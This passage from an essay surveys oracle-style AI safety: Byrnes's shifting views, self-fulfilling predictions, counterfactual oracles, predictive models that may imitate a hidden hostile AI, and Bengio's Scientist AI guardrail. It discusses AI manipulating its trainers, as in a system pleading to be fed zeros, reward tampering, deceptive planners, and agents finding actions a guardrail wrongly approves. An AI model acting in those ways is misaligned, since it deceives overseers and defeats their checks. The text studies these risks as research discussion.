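His third constraint rules out the solar cell arrangement, so accidental feedback worried him more. A system might plead in its output that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer unless somebody feeds it zeros. If a person watching the training gave in, the next inputs would be very easy to predict. Even without having seen this happen, the system might work out from general knowledge how people are likely to react to an AI. Byrnes considered removing everything about AGI from the data, which he called utterly impossible, and returning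 to self-unawareness, which he couldn't define precisely. He also considered training the system in a sealed bunker, where manipulative outputs would reach nobody.

### The bank that fails because the oracle said so

An oracle can make a self-fulfilling prediction without any mistake in reasoning. Suppose a widely trusted oracle has to announce whether a bank will fail. If it announces failure, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it announces survival, the bank survives 90% of the time. An oracle that picks the answer with the highest expected accuracy will announce failure, gaining nine percentage points of accuracy by raising the bank's chance of failure from 10% to 99%. It has told the truth and done nothing except output pixels onto a screen. Yudkowsky's patient, who kills himself after a program predicts his death, is a similar case.

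Giving probabilities instead of a yes or no does not remove the problem, because "99% likely to fail" and "90% likely to survive" would each be accurate once people heard it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes discussed a case where reporting an 80% chance of an event makes it 80% likely, while reporting 30% makes it 30% likely. An oracle that maximizes its expected score would report 80%, because that makes the outcome more certain. An oracle that reports its honest estimate could give either number, so some other factor must determine which one it gives. They saw some reason to expect training to produce honest reporting, since it takes less calculation than maximizing the score. In the bank example, an honest oracle might predict survival, but it is not guaranteed to.

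How developers train the oracle therefore makes a big difference. If they use reinforcement learning and reward accurate announcements, announcing failure earns the reward 99% of the time and announcing survival only 90%, so training pushes the oracle toward announcing failure. Gradient descent on old bank records doesn't create this bias, because those banks have already failed or survived.

Even then, feedback can arise if training continues while people use the predictions. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes imagined people secretly watching a system's expectations about stock prices. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it expects a fall. The rises it expects therefore tend to come true more often than the falls, so it gradually stops predicting falls. He suggested either keeping the effects of such trades out of the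 system's data or giving it the information that people had traded on its expectations.

Rubi and Johannes found a more basic gap, which is that historical data contain no case in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. An oracle that accounts for the effects of its answers and one that ignores them fit the data equally well, so training does not favor either. They called the second kind "consequence-blind" and considered it ideal for safety, but they thought it was unlikely to arise by default and did not know how to make it more likely. Byrnes may therefore be right that gradient descent does not push a system toward manipulation, but it does not push the system away from manipulation either.

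### Asking about a world without AI

Byrnes's second constraint was meant to deal with this. Suppose the developers ask whether the bank would fail in a world with no AGI, and that in such a world it would survive 95% of the time. No announcement can change what happens in a world without the oracle, so announcing survival is right 95% of the time and announcing failure 5%. The most accurate answer is now that the bank would survive, which is harmless to announce.

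This works better for inventions than for forecasts, since a cure that works in the imagined world should also work in this one. Rubi and Johannes noted that a world without AI might still produce useful safety research, but not good policies for delaying AGI.

They also examined Armstrong's proposal for training a "counterfactual oracle", which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Developers hide a small random share of its answers until the outcome is known, and train it only on those. But people who want an answer will probably ask again in different words, and the visible answer may then affect the outcome of the hidden one. Similarly, if two companies use counterfactual oracles to forecast computer chip prices, each oracle ignores its own forecast but takes the other's into account, so together they can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. To rule this out, the oracles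 would have to predict a world where nobody can build an oracle, and hiding answers cannot provide training data from such a world.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) likewise concluded that the imagined world should probably contain no powerful AI. It treated language models as predictors and considered what happens when people ask for something humans are unlikely to produce. An exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. In the same way, a model asked to predict a brilliant piece of research may predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be hostile.

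The danger grows as the request becomes less probable. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden hostile AI that can fake any evidence, and people ask for a text that humans would produce with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. If the hidden AI would certainly produce such a text, Bayes's rule gives

`0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91`

The model would then assign a probability of about 91% to the hostile AI being the author, and its answer could be a decent imitation of text written to manipulate the reader.

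This is a serious problem for Byrnes's cancer query, because people most need an oracle for questions that humans are unlikely to answer soon. His check for very small probabilities helps, but the safe limit depends on the probability the model assigns to a hidden AI, which will rise as AI improves. Hubinger and colleagues suggested specifying events that would slow AI down and are not too improbable, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. Even so, they expected the method to stop being safe for anything beyond what some conceivable group of humans could do. They still considered it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

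### Byrnes's change of view

By 2023 Byrnes had already given up on this approach, and the main reason he gave was limited competence rather than manipulation. A later note on *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* says he is no longer personally excited about the direction and links to an explanation he wrote in April 2021. There he recalled being "enamored" with tool AI for a month or two and named his defense of oracles as one of the results. He no longer believed that a tool trained only by self-supervised learning could be competent enough. He thought it would not help much with alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend, and that people would not plausibly agree never to build anything more competent.

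Byrnes now thought that answering hard questions and creating new knowledge require reinforcement learning. Some answers come to mind immediately, and he thought GPT-3 worked like this. For harder questions, a system has to learn to break a problem into parts, brainstorm and give up on dead ends. He compared this to learning to win a video game, because in both cases the system has to learn which choices lead to success. In July 2019 he had argued nearly the opposite, that Einstein invented relativity by recombining models in his head and that programmers could probably direct a system's attention by hand.

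The new view is close to Gwern's argument that choosing what to compute is a kind of action. Karnofsky had also cited reinforcement learning when he changed his mind in 2016. Byrnes was not certain of the new view. A couple of weeks earlier, someone had tried to persuade him to return to pure supervised learning, and he had ended up mostly confused.

Byrnes's argument from gradient descent covers only systems trained purely to predict. An oracle that also learns from rewards would need a new safety argument, even though reinforcement learning does not by itself turn an oracle into an agent.

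In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (June 2021), he returned to pure prediction, but only as one "gear" in a larger AI that plans and learns from rewards. He was slightly optimistic that developers could keep this part from manipulating anyone. The pyrite problem had seemed very important to him in 2019, when he wanted an iron-clad guarantee, but he now considered it an ordinary reasoning error that a system would mostly correct as it learned. Even a proof that the predictor was safe would be an "infinitesimal step", because he expected the AI as a whole to be dangerously misaligned by default.

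A commenter doubted even this modest optimism, arguing that training might produce a deceptive planner without ever rewarding deception, because such a system is a simpler solution. Byrnes thought that a system unable to plan in the real world would be simpler still and would predict just as well. The commenter suspected that a system with the abilities needed for good prediction would need little more to be able to plan. They did not settle the question.

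In 2022 Byrnes put a note at the top of his defense of oracles saying that it was old, had some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". The note does not identify the errors or give reasons.

The reasons he gave in 2021 affect two of his five arguments. Bootstrapping works only if the first oracle is good enough to give useful advice, and stopping at oracles works only if they are good enough that people can tolerate having nothing stronger. He kept the premise that coordination is unavoidable. In April 2021 he still expected every AGI to come with settings that trade safety for capability, and hoped that governance specialists would find a way to coordinate.

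Any effect on the other three arguments has to be inferred. If a good oracle needs reinforcement learning to direct its thoughts, it may already contain much of what a planner needs, and a rogue employee would have less work to do. Auditors could check the pixel rule as easily as before, but they would have less reason to assume the oracle is honest. Relying on oracles temporarily would also be less useful if they couldn't produce the new ideas people are waiting for. Byrnes did not discuss this last point, but in April 2021 he quoted the same line from Christiano about temporary solutions, this time in support of AGIs that try to do what their supervisors want.

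## Question-answering AI and agents in practice, 2020–2026

When Byrnes defended oracles in 2019, his example of a self-supervised system was GPT-2, which continues text a person gives it. OpenAI followed it with GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. All three responded to text with text, so by Byrnes's definition they were oracles, though weak ones. Developers have since trained such models further with reinforcement learning and connected many of them to code, files and the internet.

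### From chatbots to coding agents

In late 2021, a LessWrong user asked how Karnofsky's 2012 critique looked nearly ten years later, and Gwern answered that his own rebuttal basically stood. He pointed to military drones. Officials had promised that a person would always authorize their actions, but by then autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya, and the US Department of Defense had retreated to vaguer principles such as being "traceable". He also wrote that GPT-3 and similar systems had shown the line between tools and agents to be "very slippery and unprincipled". He compared agency to insecurity in software, since both are present by default and hard to keep out.

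The drones are decent evidence for his economic argument, since a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that doesn't. GPT-3 is weaker evidence because it took no actions, and its text had no effect until people used it. But a system that predicts human writing can also predict what a person pursuing a goal would write next, which makes a loop like Tallinn's master program very easy to write.

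Companies soon wrote such loops themselves. In February 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a program that lets its Claude models work on software. That November it released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported that the model could, without close guidance, find the fix for a complicated bug spanning several systems. A year later, the programmer Willison (2026) judged in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that this description had held up. He counted three big improvements in models and coding agents over the year.

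Karnofsky remarked in 2011 that no reasonable person would be tempted to hook Google Maps up to a car, but people evidently were tempted to hook language models up to codebases. Programming suits agents unusually well because a test can expose a mistake within seconds and the programmer can usually undo it. The person is then the slowest part of the process, and Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law applies most strongly in that situation.

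### Mathematics by question and answer

Oracles have done much better in mathematics. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and earned 35 of 42 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours each, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools. Willison quoted the OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck, who called it "a next-word prediction machine". The model is a very clear example of an oracle because it took in problems and returned proofs.

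In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced far more impressive results from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that results took about three hours of computing on average. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

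OpenAI used the word "agent", but it is unclear what the model could do while it worked. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had not described the procedure. The model might have written each proof in one go, with the proof checker Lean used only afterward, or it might have used Lean's feedback to revise its proofs as it worked. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with short summaries of the attempts.

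Using a proof checker matters less to Byrnes's argument than it seems to, because a model that consults one inside a closed computer changes nothing outside that computer. Such a model would break the constraints Byrnes set in August 2019, but it could still satisfy his screen-only rule. Either way, people got hundreds of new theorems from a system whose final output was text.

The proofs also help with Yudkowsky's worry that people would have to take a tool's answers on faith. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, so a computer can confirm each step even if no person follows the reasoning. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012, someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. For the zeta function result, that statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from a standard library.

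Few other subjects offer anything like this. No program can certify that a drug is safe, and a chemist has to run experiments to test a solar cell. Mathematics also needs no experiments in the outside world, so an oracle loses little of what Gwern thought agents gain by acting. The October papers are therefore strong evidence that an oracle can produce new knowledge, but weak evidence about how much worse than an agent it would do in biology or engineering.

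Even in mathematics, people limit how much AI speeds up the work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated a productivity gain of about 50% from AI, although it could often do in minutes what would otherwise take hours. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.5 means that the steps AI barely helps with took about two-thirds of the original time. Making the AI faster would then gain almost nothing. Dynomight counts understanding the result as part of doing mathematics, but still thought the work could go much faster with a human brain in the loop if people reorganized it around AI. This is one person's estimate, but it shows how an oracle can be very good at its own step and still leave its user far behind a fully automatic rival.

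### Choosing experiments without running them

Bootstrapping, Byrnes's first answer to the competitiveness objection, needs an oracle that can recommend useful experiments for people to run. Sherburn (2026) tested nearly that ability in *TasteVal*. The model being tested plays a "Researcher", which designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. A "Coder" agent carries out each experiment and reports the result. The Coder is the same for every model tested, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer.

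The test has eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours by the clock. The score compares how much computing the expert and the model need for equally good results:

`multiplier = expert's experimental compute / model's experimental compute`

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models in the test, with a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is quite uncertain. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per task, and a run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as a run by an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores showed no similar acceleration.

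So a model can do valuable research while a person or another system runs the experiments, which is encouraging for bootstrapping. But the Coder is also an agent. Replacing it with a person would make each round much slower without changing the multiplier, which counts computing but not human labor. TasteVal also has no condition in which one model both designs and runs the experiments, so it can't measure how much is lost by dividing the work.

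Choosing a good problem seems to be harder for AI models than choosing experiments on a problem they have been given. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what human scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse on its concrete approaches.

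Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a failure. Still, they suggest a reasonable division of labor for the near future, in which people choose the questions and an oracle works out how to answer them. An oracle-only project would then lose less than if AI were also better at choosing the questions.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio revived the case for AI that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" trained to explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. Its world-model generates theories that could explain the data, and its "inference machine" uses them to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their outputs.

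The paper avoids equations, but the calculation is the standard Bayesian one:

`P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories T of P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data)`

Suppose the system is 90% confident in a theory that gives some action a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and 10% confident in another that gives it a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1%. Including the less likely theory makes the estimated risk about 30 times larger, which could easily change the decision.

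Bengio and colleagues proposed using the Scientist AI in science, in research on building smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. An agent would submit each proposed action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was low enough. The guardrail proposal largely accepts the competitiveness objection, since it assumes that somebody builds agents anyway.

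The reasons given for avoiding agents go beyond the danger of badly chosen goals. A system that learns by imitating people may also pick up self-preservation and deceit. A system that learns from rewards may discover that taking control of the reward earns more of it than doing the task. By early 2025, one leading developer had seen a model try this and fail. Reward tampering is a serious possibility for oracles too, because a system that only writes text can still learn to write whatever its grader rates highly. But a few failed attempts by one model don't establish how often training produces a lasting aim of this kind.

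Several of the safeguards closely resemble Byrnes's constraints from 2019. The training objective doesn't depend on how the system's answers affect the world, and people can restrict their questions to hypothetical situations. In 2021, however, Byrnes decided that creating new knowledge requires reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues instead argued that a system can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs, so scientific discovery doesn't need reinforcement learning agents. TasteVal doesn't settle this disagreement, because it tested general-purpose models and not a system built on the Scientist AI plan.

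Another difficulty is that no computer can add up every possible theory, so the guardrail relies on neural networks to approximate the sum. The approximation will be more accurate in some cases than in others, and a capable agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve may find cases where the estimate of harm is badly wrong.

A commenter made the more basic objection that the system is an agent if people plan to run the experiments it suggests or otherwise act on its advice. Another commenter replied that whether it is an agent depends on how developers train it, not on how people use it. An agent selects outputs to bring about some result, so its outputs change if people will respond differently, whereas an oracle selects the true answer, which stays the same whatever people do with it. The commenter set aside self-fulfilling predictions, whose truth does depend on how people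 respond.

The reply works less well for plans than for ordinary questions of fact, such as the melting point of tin, whose answers do not depend on how anyone intends to use them. One participant asked what happens if people request code for a robot and install whatever comes back. The true answer to "which code would make this robot earn the most money?" comes from a search for the most effective code, including code that earns money by fraud. The oracle has no stake in the outcome, but a robot running that code would behave much like an agent with the goal of making the most money. The commenter who defended oracles conceded that a feedback loop around one could produce dangerous agency, but worried much less about a single plan.

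### Screens and autonomy

Byrnes's screen-only rule applies to a system's output, while Bengio and colleagues, in their Scientist AI plan, care mainly about whether the system pursues goals. The model behind the October 2026 mathematics papers could satisfy Byrnes's rule, since its results were text. It might well fail the Scientist AI criterion if OpenAI trained it to maximize a reward for correct proofs.

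The guardrail has the opposite problem. It has no goals of its own, but it approves or blocks an agent's actions automatically, without anyone first reading its answers on a screen. Byrnes's rule would forbid the guardrail if it counted as an AGI, and would also forbid the agent it monitors. A government that adopted the rule would therefore have to give up one of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues proposed for non-agentic AI.

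Inspectors would still find the screen rule easier to enforce. To learn whether a system pursues goals, they would need its training records and probably a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has. Bengio and colleagues also listed ways to limit an agent without banning it: confining its knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, or keeping it from planning far ahead. These limits are all matters of degree, so they bring back the blurry boundaries that Byrnes hoped to avoid, but a company could adopt them without giving up its coding agents.

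### Byrnes's views in 2026

Byrnes now works on the dangers of "brain-like" AGI, which would learn and plan by reinforcement learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 dialogue with a fictional optimist, he argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie, cheat and disregard human life whenever that serves its ends. He thought an AI could accomplish impressive things only by consequentialism, in which it wants some future outcome and searches for actions that lead to it, or by imitating people.

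He attributed almost all the abilities of today's language models to imitation, and said this is why they are not ruthless by default. This is a more favorable view of text predictors than his 2021 remarks might suggest. But he expected imitation to fall well short of superintelligence. He thought that either language models would stay mostly imitative and somebody would invent a different kind of AI, or somebody would change language models until they drew on the full power of consequentialism. He expected the resulting AI to be ruthless by default in both cases, unless researchers find a new technique to prevent it.

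In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asked whether they would invent new sciences, as humans have since the Stone Age. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, but if they kept what worked, measured against some objective, over the centuries that objective would replace what they had learned from people. He believed that current language models could never invent new sciences on their own.

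One commenter objected that a perfect imitator of humans would also imitate the way humans invent things. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which the person changed. Another commenter thought that a good character instilled by training would more likely than not survive further learning. Byrnes answered that such training works because people who write that they will be honest usually are, and the model has learned this from their text. He added that the further the model drifts from that text, the less reason there is to expect the method to work.

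The mathematics papers of October 2026 make his position harder to defend. If imitation produced them, it can go much further beyond human work than he had allowed. If they came from reinforcement learning, today's models depend on it more than he thought and are, by his own argument, closer to the dangerous kind. He could fairly answer that working for three hours on a problem chosen by people is very different from spending a thousand years in a sealed box. He may be right about the box, but an oracle could be enormously useful without passing that test.

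Byrnes now has little hope that a world-model could be useful on its own. He told a commenter that a learning system like the human cortex could do nothing "nontrivially useful in the world" without reinforcement learning. The commenter had suggested keeping the world-model separate from the reinforcement learning, so that people could run an AI's plans through the model and check them for harm before the AI acted. Byrnes asked how anyone would read such a model. He imagined ten million unlabeled items joined by a billion connections, with each plan a list of a few thousand item numbers.

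Human review would also be too slow. Byrnes guessed that an AI working at human speed would consult its world-model about five times a second, so a person who spent one minute on each step would need 300 days to review one day of its work. Meanwhile, he wrote, a rival firm would be running 100,000 copies at full speed. The commenter then proposed stopping at human-level AI and putting an embargo on anything stronger. Byrnes doubted that such a stopping point existed, because anyone who could build one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million of them together. He expected superintelligence to follow within a year or two at most.
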